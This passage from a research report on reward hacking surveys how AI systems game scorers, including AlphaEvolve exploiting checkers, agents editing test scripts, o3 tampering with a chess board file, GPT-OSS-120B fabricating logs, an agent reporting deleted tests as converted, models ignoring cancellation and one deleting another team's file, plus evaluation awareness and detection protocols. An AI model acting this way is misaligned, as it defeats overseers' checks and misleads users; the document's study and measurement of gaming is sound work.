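| Addresses the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound and thorough | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The experts judged that optimising against a fixed language-model scorer improved the plans overall, but the plans also became more complicated and less practical. The frozen grader's scores did not reflect this. As training went on, it scored the plans higher for using money and effort efficiently, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that had helped to choose the training examples but did not supply the reward, scored them lower.

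The overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps, when the frozen grader's score kept rising but Claude's no longer kept up. Later plans included more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, before the scores diverged, so the experts' 70% doesn't show how they would have judged a later version.

### Discoveries and exploited checkers in mathematics

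AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, produced both real discoveries and gaming in the same project. It uses a language model to write programs that search for mathematical objects, scores the objects with a fixed program, and has the language model modify the programs whose objects score best. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight.

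One success concerned Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a slightly smaller construction in three dimensions, over a type of finite number system. The scorer could test only a limited number of cases, but a second AI system proved a formula for the construction's size, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The proof showed that the construction works in every case the formula covers.

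Another success was a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two bends. AlphaEvolve found one with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of about 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier candidates. Tang (2026), in *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem*, reran the published checking program on AlphaEvolve's solution and got 1.8179. Tang then found a larger solid, with a certified volume of 1.8558. The step of the checking program that goes from individual points to whole cubes still lacks a proof.

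Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon". Some scorers checked a condition only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve found objects that met it there but not in between. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function by putting questions to a cheap language model that had access to the answer. It found phrasings that made the model reveal the function, and its best programs only optimised how fast they could do this. The researchers fixed this by restricting the model's answers to "yes" or "no".

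A scorer can also underrate a correct solution. In one logic puzzle, three guards knew where a $110 prize was, and some of them lied. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always locate the prize, but its average winnings were only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards made mistakes. It tried simpler wording, then told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. The original solution had deserved that score, but AlphaEvolve got it by breaking the rules of the puzzle.

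Other researchers have had similar experiences. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that would track progress in an algebraic procedure. In the first few runs, the programs it produced exploited data that revealed how many steps had already taken place. *An explicit mono-monostatic polyhedron* (2026) describes how Claude designed and ran a search for a flat-faced solid with just one stable and one unstable balancing position. The first apparent success was a broken, infinitely large shape that passed the checks. After the checks were improved, the search found a genuine polyhedron.

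This kind of gaming doesn't require a language model. Tang used ordinary numerical methods to enlarge the sofa, and these raised the score in three ways without improving the shape. One was to add detail that counted as extra volume on a coarse grid but disappeared on a finer one.

### Where the gains held

The amount of search doesn't explain why some gains held up when checked and others didn't. AlphaEvolve may use thousands of language-model calls on a problem, and the programs it writes can try millions of objects. That is far more search than the 100 steps on KernelBench, yet many of AlphaEvolve's results held up.

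The mathematical problems had a complete definition of success, so a careful enough program could check, for example, whether a sofa fits through the corridor. The search could often use a quick, approximate scorer because a stricter check came afterwards. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) ran its search in ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, then confirmed the result using exact fractions. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) checked its record-breaking arrangements of circles with a separate program that shared no code with the solver and allowed no overlap at all.

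A compiler's tests can cover only a few of the programs that people might write. The scoring was similarly limited when AlphaEvolve worked on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task was to find the best tiling for grids of any size, but the researchers scored AlphaEvolve only on sizes that were perfect squares. It found the best answer for all of those, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

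The results also depend on which measure is used to choose the final version. AIDE chose the lookup table by its visible score, but would have kept the genuine compiler if it had used the hidden tests. The self-improving agents were kept only if they did well on private data, and Goel and colleagues used a stronger grader to decide when to stop training. A measure used in this way is no longer fully independent, because the search can start to favour versions that benefit from its errors. The experts' opinions are better evidence that the research plans improved, because they weren't used to choose the version.

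Manchuliantsau's business plans had neither advantage during the five rounds of revision, because the only feedback came from a formula that didn't measure whether a missing step was necessary.

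## What evidence separates gaming from honest improvement?

Calling a score gain "gaming" means claiming that the target didn't rise as much as the score and that a loophole explains the difference. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. For example, hidden tests can show that a program is worse than its score suggests without showing why, and a careful reader may find a trick in the code that never affected the score. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

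| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Whether the target rose with the score | Why it didn't |
| Removal of a suspected loophole | Whether that loophole produced the gain | Whether there were others |
| Control search, with random edits or a corrected scorer | How far the gain depended on the planner or on the flaw | Whether the plan is any good |
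| Planted loophole with a known signature | Whether the planner uses that flaw | What it does with other flaws |
| Inspection of the plan | What changed | Whether the change matters, if the reader shares the scorer's blind spots |
| The model's stated reasoning | Sometimes, that the model knew | Almost everything, if the reasoning looks innocent |

The order is only a rough guide. For example, Codex submitted a 2,900-line table as a compiler, and anyone who opened it could see, without any hidden tests, that it was not a compiler.

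### Why a gap is not enough

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examined why some code passes visible tests but fails hidden ones. It gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could open and edit the visible tests, but up to ten tests per problem stayed hidden. Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test.

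Seven of those 14 were reward hacks, such as programs with the expected answers written into them. Three used heuristics, which are shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test, so a large gap was stronger evidence of a reward hack than a small one. But a gap alone was about as likely to have another cause as to come from a reward hack.

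Chance also produces gaps, since the top-scoring plan tends to be overrated even when the scorer has no loophole. A gap may also arise because the held-out test covers something new, as when Claude's C Compiler was given invalid programs that its developers had never tested it on. The SpecBench gap that Zhao and colleagues measured is smaller for stronger models, so it partly reflects ability.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) shows that the gap between an agent's score and its actual performance can be the same whether the agent games the task or fails honestly. In the paper's task, an agent must match four required orders to delivery records. The researchers scripted an honest run in which the agent tried every order, got some entries wrong and marked them all complete. It scored 1.0, although only half of the required entries were correct. A run that games the task by leaving required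 orders out of its scope can have the same score and the same gap. The gaming run's report is literally true, whereas the honest run's report overstates its accuracy, so someone who read only the reports might suspect the wrong agent.

Measuring the gap before and after optimisation helps separate gaming from poor programming. Poor programming should produce a gap in the first draft, whereas gaming should widen the gap as the score rises. But selecting lucky results also widens the gap, so the comparison still needs a control.

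A planner may still be gaming its scorer when a held-out measure agrees with the score, because both measures may have the same flaw. In three EvilGenie submissions, a heuristic passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones. The researchers had drawn both sets at random from the same suite, which covered the problem poorly. Gabor and colleagues also describe GenProg, an early program-repair system that had to fix a sorting routine. Its repaired version returned an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order. Any number of hidden tests with the same check would have missed the fault. Similarly, a second valuation formula would be a poor held-out measure for business plans if it also counted only the steps listed in the plan.

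An agent can also cheat without gaining anything. In one EvilGenie run, Google's Gemini edited the testing script, but the program it submitted was correct and would have passed the original script. The researchers counted this as reward hacking because Gemini edited the script, even though its score was accurate.

### Removing the suspected loophole

If a loophole produced a gain, closing it should make the gain disappear. For example, the contract-review agents' score fell after Wahi's team removed the saved answers and the file-reading tools. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar case from the evaluation company Scale AI, in which models with internet access were looking up benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

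Both removals were rather broad, because Hugging Face also hosts material that a model could use legitimately, and an agent without file tools may do worse for reasons unrelated to gaming. A written plan allows a narrower test, where someone restores only the missing step and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the planner for the medical-device company deleted the approval step and also found a supplier who cut development costs from $1 million to $0.8 million. The score would rise from 1.4 to 7.7. If the approval step were restored, the score would be 1.6. So 6.1 of the 6.3-point gain would come from deleting the step, and the remaining 0.2 would be an honest improvement.

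A related method tests the scorer directly. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) built pairs of runs in which a software agent met exactly the same goals by the end, so any difference in score had to be inflation. In a typical attack, the agent met an extra goal and then undid it. Across 15 pairs, a scorer that rated each run by its highest progress at any point gave the attacking runs 0.252 more on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

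Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, undoing real progress to see whether the score fell. That scorer's score never fell in 14 trials. One language-model judge lowered its score in 10 of them, and another, which had written its own checklist for each task, lowered its score in 12. A scorer that looked only at the final state did perfectly on both tests, but the researchers point out that the test design guaranteed this, because the scorer used the same facts they had used to match the runs. They prompted a model to attack the scorers, so their figures don't show how often a planner would do so unprompted.

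Both tests also apply to plans. Merging two steps without dropping any work shouldn't change the score, and removing necessary work shouldn't raise it. The business-plan formula passes the first test but fails the second.

### Comparing searches

Restoring a missing step to a plan can show that leaving it out raised the score, but not whether the planner did anything more skilful than cut steps at random. Comparing the planner with a search that makes random edits can test that, provided the search scores as many versions of each plan as the planner did. Manchuliantsau reports that 21 of 26 plans were gamed, but doesn't make this comparison.

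A second control gives the same planner a corrected scorer. If the planner now finds honest improvements, the loophole had kept it from finding them. If its score hardly changes, there may have been few honest improvements to find. The correction can introduce errors, such as penalising a legitimate deletion, so evaluators should test the corrected scorer on a few deletions known to be harmless.

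Rating every version with two scorers shows the divergence as it happens. The gameable scorer uses only what a busy user would look at, while the robust scorer accounts for how the planner got the result. The planner receives only the gameable score. For a business plan, the gameable scorer could be the formula, and the robust scorer could be the same formula applied after an expert has restored any missing work.

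Rescoring a plan with a more robust scorer measures how much the original score overstates the plan's quality, which counting detected cheats does not. It also works without anyone guessing the trick in advance. But a robust scorer is usually slow or expensive, since otherwise developers would already be using it, and it may have loopholes of its own.

### Planting a loophole

Researchers can avoid arguments about what counts as gaming by planting the loophole themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in a set of text games called Hack-Verifiable TextArena, each with a mock file system. In single-player games, the file system contained either a hidden file with the solution or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, it contained the opponent's instructions or a file whose contents the opponent would see every turn. Fixed rules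 recorded a hack whenever the model used one of these, so no judge was needed.

The researchers ran 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three games with memory kept from one game to the next. On average, the models hacked in 17.2% of runs. They exploited the planted bug most often, at 34.8%, followed by the opponent's instructions at 17.5%, the hidden solution at 12.7% and tampering with the opponent's input at 3.8%.

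How often a model exploited one loophole did not reliably predict how often it exploited another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden solution in 56.3% of runs but never tampered with its opponent's input. An experiment that plants one omission in a plan scorer would therefore leave much unknown about how models would treat the scorer's other flaws.

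The rules reliably identify what a model did, but they don't measure how much it gained. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model would have won anyway. Roth and colleagues report that models won 52.1% of the games in which they didn't hack. Comparing that figure with the models' overall win rate wouldn't show how much hacking helped. Models hacked more on harder puzzles, so the games without hacks were probably easier.

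Plans written in prose rarely leave such a clear trace. When Liu and colleagues planted loopholes in rule systems, they needed a language-model judge to decide whether a plan had used one.

### Finding an omission by reading the plan

Manchuliantsau compared four ways to detect a deleted step, using one shortened version of each of the 26 business plans.

| Detector | Omissions found | False flags on unedited plans |
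|---|---|---|
| Structural check | 11 of 26 | 33 of 111 steps |
| Language-model judge seeing one step | 16 of 26 | 23 of 111 steps |
| Language-model judge seeing the whole plan | 23 of 26 | 25 of 26 plans |
| Typed-state check | 26 of 26 | 0 of 26 plans |

The first two rows count falsely flagged steps and the last two count falsely flagged plans, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The plans had just over four steps on average. If false flags on steps were independent, the one-step judge would wrongly flag roughly 60% of plans and the structural check nearly 80%. The length of the step descriptions also matters. In an earlier check with shorter descriptions, the one-step judge caught 20 of 26 omissions instead of 16.

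The whole-plan judge flagged nearly everything, so a flag from it was no evidence that anyone had shortened the plan. Some of its 25 "false" flags may still have been right, because "honest" here only means unedited. A language model wrote these plans from short company descriptions and could easily have left out necessary work.

The typed-state check, the detector from the five-round experiment, compares each plan with a record made from the original plan, so it was almost certain to raise no false flags. If the original plan left out approval, the record would have left it out too.

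The 26 detections were also easier than they look. After each cut, the deleted step's result was attributed to the previous step, whose own work had not changed. The code was written to find this kind of mismatch. Revisions that merge and reword steps are a much harder test.

Manchuliantsau then showed the whole-plan judge both versions of each plan. In all 26 pairs, it chose the original as more complete but the shortened version as the better plan. The judge could evidently detect the omission when asked about completeness. Manchuliantsau's explanation is that the omission improved the plan's finances, which counted for more when the judge was choosing the better plan.

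If that is right, the judge had adopted the formula's error, and its agreement with the formula would not be evidence that the plans had improved. The evidence comes from one family of judges, with a single answer per question, but the result was in the same direction for every pair. Anyone using a judge to look for gaming should probably ask it what is missing, and ask about overall quality separately.

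Language-model judges did much better in EvilGenie. On problems with clear tests, GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known hacks, and Gabor and colleagues found that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. Recognising a program with the answers written into it is easier than noticing that a business plan leaves out work. The evidence is also thin. Only about a dozen of the 308 submissions used to compare judges were hacks, and the reported rates imply that four of those were on problems with clear tests. The reviewers mainly read submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so they could have missed a hack that fooled all the detectors.

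On METR's longer and more complicated tasks, a judge missed 16.7% of hacks, the same share as in EvilGenie, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with about 1% in EvilGenie. The higher rate of false flags matters a lot when gaming is rare. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. With those error rates, a judge would catch 15 of the hacks and flag about 35 honest runs, so most of its flags would be wrong.

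Results also depend on how closely auditors check the runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an individual check of each of 1,518 runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, so closer checking can't explain the whole difference, but a low count from a quick audit is weak evidence that cheating is rare.

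### What the model says about its own work

A model's reasoning is weak evidence about gaming, partly because a model can game a test without meaning to. NIST argues that when a test is meant to measure ability, what matters is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. A score can be just as misleading if the model thought its shortcut was allowed.

A model's written reasoning is more useful as evidence when it reveals a shortcut than when it doesn't. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, which is visible in the reasoning, from implicit reward hacking, where the model gives a plausible but made-up account that hides the exploit. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions make implicit hacking easy, because a model can pick the right answer from a very small set of options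 without solving the problem.

Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated isn't much better. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

A model's private reasoning can reveal problems that its final report leaves out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case from ordinary use in which an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but told the user that the tests had been converted.

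A model's false description of its own work can make a correct accusation of cheating look mistaken. In a test of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, some of a grader's cheating verdicts at first looked like errors. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) explains that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

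### Strategies written in plain English

A learned strategy is easier to inspect if the planner can learn only by rewriting its instructions, because whatever it learns must then be somewhere in the text. This method is called prompt optimisation, and Wahi's contract-review system also used it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) compared prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards.

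In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of trusting users but not of sceptical ones. The optimised prompt explicitly told the model to look for signs that the user checked advice with professionals, to debunk the belief if it found them, and to endorse the belief if the user tended to follow advice blindly. Models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't share the belief, and very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust. Across all three settings, prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described it, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of trained models that hacked about as often.

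A readable strategy also makes it easy to remove the instructions suspected of causing hacking. When the researchers had a language model delete the lines about hacking, the hacking generally decreased and the legitimate gains remained. In a few cases, odd leftover instructions still caused some hacking, so it is worth having a person also read the edited prompt.

The optimised prompt may not mention hacking that the model already did before optimisation. In an early version of a word-game setting, the model was supposed to criticise its own answers so that a judge could grade them, but it often skipped the criticism from the start. This raised its score, so the prompt didn't need to include that trick. The same could happen with business plans if a model already tends to leave out steps when it edits. Optimised prompts also earned less reward than reinforcement learning in two of the three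 settings, so they may not reveal every hack that training would have found.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

All these methods assume that the planner behaves in the experiment as it would in ordinary use. peralice tested this assumption by adding one sentence to the start of a task with a planted shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

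This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The sentence mentions behaviour, so it may also have worked as a hint about what the user cared about. Adding a sentence about something else, such as measuring speed, would help separate the two explanations.

Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of the tasks in peralice's own benchmark of planted shortcuts. But on an ordinary programming task with accidentally flawed scoring, it tuned its code to the test data and moved work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured. A model that avoids obvious planted shortcuts may therefore still exploit an unintended flaw.

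Low gaming rates on published tests are hard to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a tracker by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in how the models behave in such scenarios, but the rates alone don't show whether a model games less or recognises tests more often.

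Developers already measure test awareness, but they measure its effects less often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic found signs that awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little idea of how much it changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

Records of real work avoid most of this problem, since users' requests seldom look like tests. Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. But real sessions have no known loophole or held-out measure, so that figure can't be read as a rate of gaming.

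### A protocol for one plan experiment

Suppose a researcher uses 60 business plans to test whether a particular planner games a particular valuation formula. Before starting, the researcher fixes the model version, the prompt, the formula, the number of revisions (say five) and the rule that the highest-scoring version is selected. In the prompt, the researcher asks for a higher score and allows deletions, without hinting that deletions could raise the score. One group of experts lists the work that each original plan needs, including anything the plan leaves out. The researcher adds any missing work before the planner starts revising, so that it can't be mistaken for work the planner removed.

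Each plan then goes through four searches, all starting from the same text and all producing five scored versions:

- The planner revises the plan and sees the formula's score after each version.
- The planner revises the plan without seeing any scores, and the formula picks the winner at the end.
- A program makes random edits of the kinds the planner may make, and the formula picks the winner.
- The planner sees scores from a corrected formula, which charges for any work on the experts' list that the plan omits.

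A second group of experts compares each winning plan with its original, without knowing the scores or which search produced it. They judge separately whether any necessary work is missing and which plan they would rather carry out. No one from the first group can take part, because that group's mistakes are already built into the corrected formula. Without telling the experts, the researcher also includes some plans in which a person has merged steps without dropping any work. If the experts often report missing work in these plans, their other reports of missing work are less reliable.

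If the experts find an omission, someone restores the missing work at its original cost and chance of success, then rescores the plan with the formula. A plan counts as gamed if restoring the work removes at least half of the score gain. This cut-off is arbitrary, so the researcher should choose it in advance and report the full distribution. A deletion doesn't count against the planner if the experts agree the step was unnecessary.

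| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Many gamed plans with score feedback, far fewer without it or with random edits | Gaming that depends on the planner's use of the score |
| About as many gamed plans without feedback | The planner's editing habits create omissions, and selection keeps them |
| About as many gamed plans with random edits | Gaming, but no sign that the planner understood the scorer |
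| Gains survive and the experts prefer the new plans | Honest improvement |
| Gains survive but the experts see no improvement | Another loophole, or a real gain that the experts missed |

The corrected formula helps interpret the first three results. If the experts prefer the plans produced using it, honest improvements were available and the original formula didn't reward them enough.

Every plan goes through every search, so we can compare the searches plan by plan. Suppose 25 plans are gamed only in the search with score feedback and 10 only in the search with random edits. If the two searches were equally likely to produce gaming, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time. A split of 18 to 17 would be no evidence that the planner did better than chance.

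The researcher should also repeat the first search twice on fresh copies, once with a sentence saying that the experiment measures behaviour and once with an unrelated sentence of the same length. If only the first sentence reduces gaming, the planner's behaviour depends on what it is told about the test, and the main result may not hold in ordinary use.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with evaluating language models, lists what a defensible report of reward hacking should include. The report should state the unit of analysis, which here is the plan, and whether the model can inspect the scoring code, which the planner here can't. It should also give the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. Five versions of one plan don't count as five independent runs, because each revision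 builds on the last.

If none of the 60 plans is gamed, that is evidence that this planner doesn't game this formula within five revisions. The true rate of gaming could still be as high as about 5%, and anyone planning to run hundreds of revisions would need to test that separately.

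## Does the gaming come from the model, its training or the instructions?

Even if that experiment showed a planner gaming the formula, people would still disagree about why. One explanation is that the planner was following the prompt, which asked for a higher score. Another is that training rewards whatever a grader accepts, which may leave the model seeking high grades even when nobody asks it to. A third is that any search for high scores ends up at the loophole, so the gaming needs no explanation specific to the model.

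These explanations suggest different remedies. If the instructions cause the gaming, users can reword them. If training causes it, rewording may not be enough, but switching to another model might help. If any search would find the loophole, the only options are to improve the scorer or to search less. All three explanations could be partly true of the same planner.

### Was the model only following instructions?

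Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told OpenAI's o3 model to beat Stockfish, a chess program too strong for it. o3 never won a fair game, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, comments that nothing had malfunctioned, because the model used an unintended loophole to pursue the objective Palisade gave it.

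On this view, bad behaviour after an ambiguous order shows only that the order was badly written. A model ordered to win isn't told whether it may edit the board, and if it guesses wrong, it may still be trying to obey. The same objection applies to the business-plan prompt, because it asked for a higher score and allowed deletions.

Small changes in wording can change gaming rates a lot. In a later version of the chess test, o3 hacked in 72% of runs with the basic prompt. Adding "Please don't cheat" cut the rate to 12%, while asking o3 not to modify the board cut it only to 25%. For o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, the rate rose from 16% to 41% when the researchers told it to win at all costs.

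Kouremetis found a similar effect across 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. One version of the prompt told the models to solve each task legitimately and not to look up the answer. The strictest version also listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under that version, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter prompts than without them. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

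Ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation, because clear bans did not end the cheating. All five models in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cheated, though none was prompted to. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

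An experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, is even harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The model had to identify a secret number from unreliable hints. Under the prompt's rules, using any other source of information was cheating, and the model could submit −1 as an honest way out. It still cheated in 41 of 98 runs. It cheated much less when the researchers told it that a grader would review all its commands. When they told it that the grader would review only its log of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and fabricated log entries in 26 of them, which a model that had merely misread the rules would have had no reason to do.

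Researchers also tested whether models would stop when told to. They asked models to make a program draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, and to undo their changes if they failed. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code each missed the target and kept their changes in only one run, so this is weak evidence. When told that the project was cancelled and needed no further work, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently kept optimising. Gemini did so even when asked to end the session immediately.

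Carrying on with a cancelled task suggests that a model's tendency to finish tasks can override its latest instructions, although a defender of the instruction view could say that the model was still obeying the original request. Carrying on isn't gaming, but a planner with the same tendency might keep raising a plan's score after the user had asked it to stop cutting steps.

### Does training teach models to seek the grade?

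Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including cheating that the grader doesn't detect. MIRI lists this effect among its main findings, and NIST warns evaluators that models may have had chances to learn such strategies in training. If this is right, models with more reinforcement learning should cheat more, even when they aren't told to get a high score.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step office and programming work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The prompt asked the model to complete the task and didn't mention a score. Each task had an honest solution and at least one shortcut. In one task, the model had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log. The honest solution took about eight commands, but in one run o3 found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers in two commands.

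Fixed rules flagged each exploit from the record of commands and file changes. The table shows the percentage of cases with an exploit for six of the models, on the standard tasks and on harder versions with the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
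| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison, because they share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero exploited far more often in all four kinds of task.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because everything after the initial training differs. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or the example answers may have taught V3 not to. Either way the cause lies in training, but in the second case reinforcement learning would be less responsible than it looks. The low rates also can't be simple counts of runs. Each kind of task had ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet V3's rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%. Small differences near the bottom of the table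 therefore mean little, though this can hardly explain a gap of 13 points.

A stronger test would compare versions of one model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, using a task where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If later versions more often produced what the grader rewards, that would support the claim that training makes models optimize for the grade. This evidence would be much more direct than a comparison of two separate models.

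More varied training might not prevent gaming. Variety should discourage narrow tricks, because a trick that works in one training environment may fail in the others. But aiming for whatever the grader rewards could work in all of them, so varied training could in principle encourage a more general kind of gaming.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach gaming, however. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce it in Qwen 3 coding models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, and these models may hardly ever have tried an exploit. In a different experiment, language models of up to 14 billion parameters trained in small grid worlds with flawed rewards kept settling on the flawed strategy, whatever the researchers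 changed. The models' first competent attempts already earned the flawed reward, so they never found the safe strategy.

Results on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks suggest that training alone doesn't explain gaming. The exploits were no easier to find, but a successful honest solution took a median of 23 commands instead of 12. No model's exploit rate fell, and even the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks produced a few. The increase for either Claude model could be chance, but the pattern across all 13 models could not. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, which studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in simple games, describes gaming as a cost-benefit analysis. That fits these results, as honest work became harder while cheating took the same effort.

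### How far do models differ?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, each variant of a scenario runs five times, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. The table combines Gray Swan's rates for four models with Faisal's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

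| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five models faced the same scenarios, so the loopholes can't explain why some models gamed the scorer more than others. Even among Google's models, the amount of gaming differed by a factor of almost eight. This is strong evidence that gaming depends partly on the model, at least for single attempts. It also suggests that developers can reduce gaming without giving up reinforcement learning, because all the leading companies use it heavily to train their current models.

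Gaming can be likely in a search over many attempts even if it is rare in single attempts. If each attempt had a 0.8% chance of cheating, 100 attempts would include at least one cheat 55% of the time, and a scorer that overrates cheats would then pick it. The real chance depends on how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean a 20% rate in one scenario and none in the rest. In that case, 20 attempts at the one scenario would include a cheat about 99% of the time, while attempts at the others might never include one.

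Some of the rates may also be low because the models recognised that they were being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, plausibly notices tests without writing this in its reasoning. Rates vary much less in the UK AISI tests, where the highest was less than twice the lowest. But that comparison covers only five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the highest rate in the tracker belongs to a Google model.

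A model's gaming rate also depends on what the researchers count. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, but it gamed 84% of the KernelBench tasks described earlier. Thaman counted actions, such as reading the grader's files or altering a test. The KernelBench researchers counted results, so a model could avoid anything that looked like cheating and still be counted as gaming if its gain wasn't real.

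It helps to separate intent from effect, because a planner that tends to write short plans may drop a necessary step out of habit and get the same score as if it had done so deliberately. In Thaman's tests, among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, and the models commonly described the shortcut as efficient or practical. It is unclear whether these justifications were sincere or rationalisations.

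Whether a founder can rely on a particular plan depends only on how the gaming affected that plan. Intent matters more for predicting what the planner might do next. A planner that omits steps by accident is unlikely to hide the omission, but GPT-OSS-120B, which invented its log of guesses, might fool a reviewer as well as a scorer.

### Learning to cheat from other agents

Gaming can also depend on what a model has seen other models do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained any submissions. Another experiment used agents that rarely cheated alone, and 94% of them cheated after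 seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

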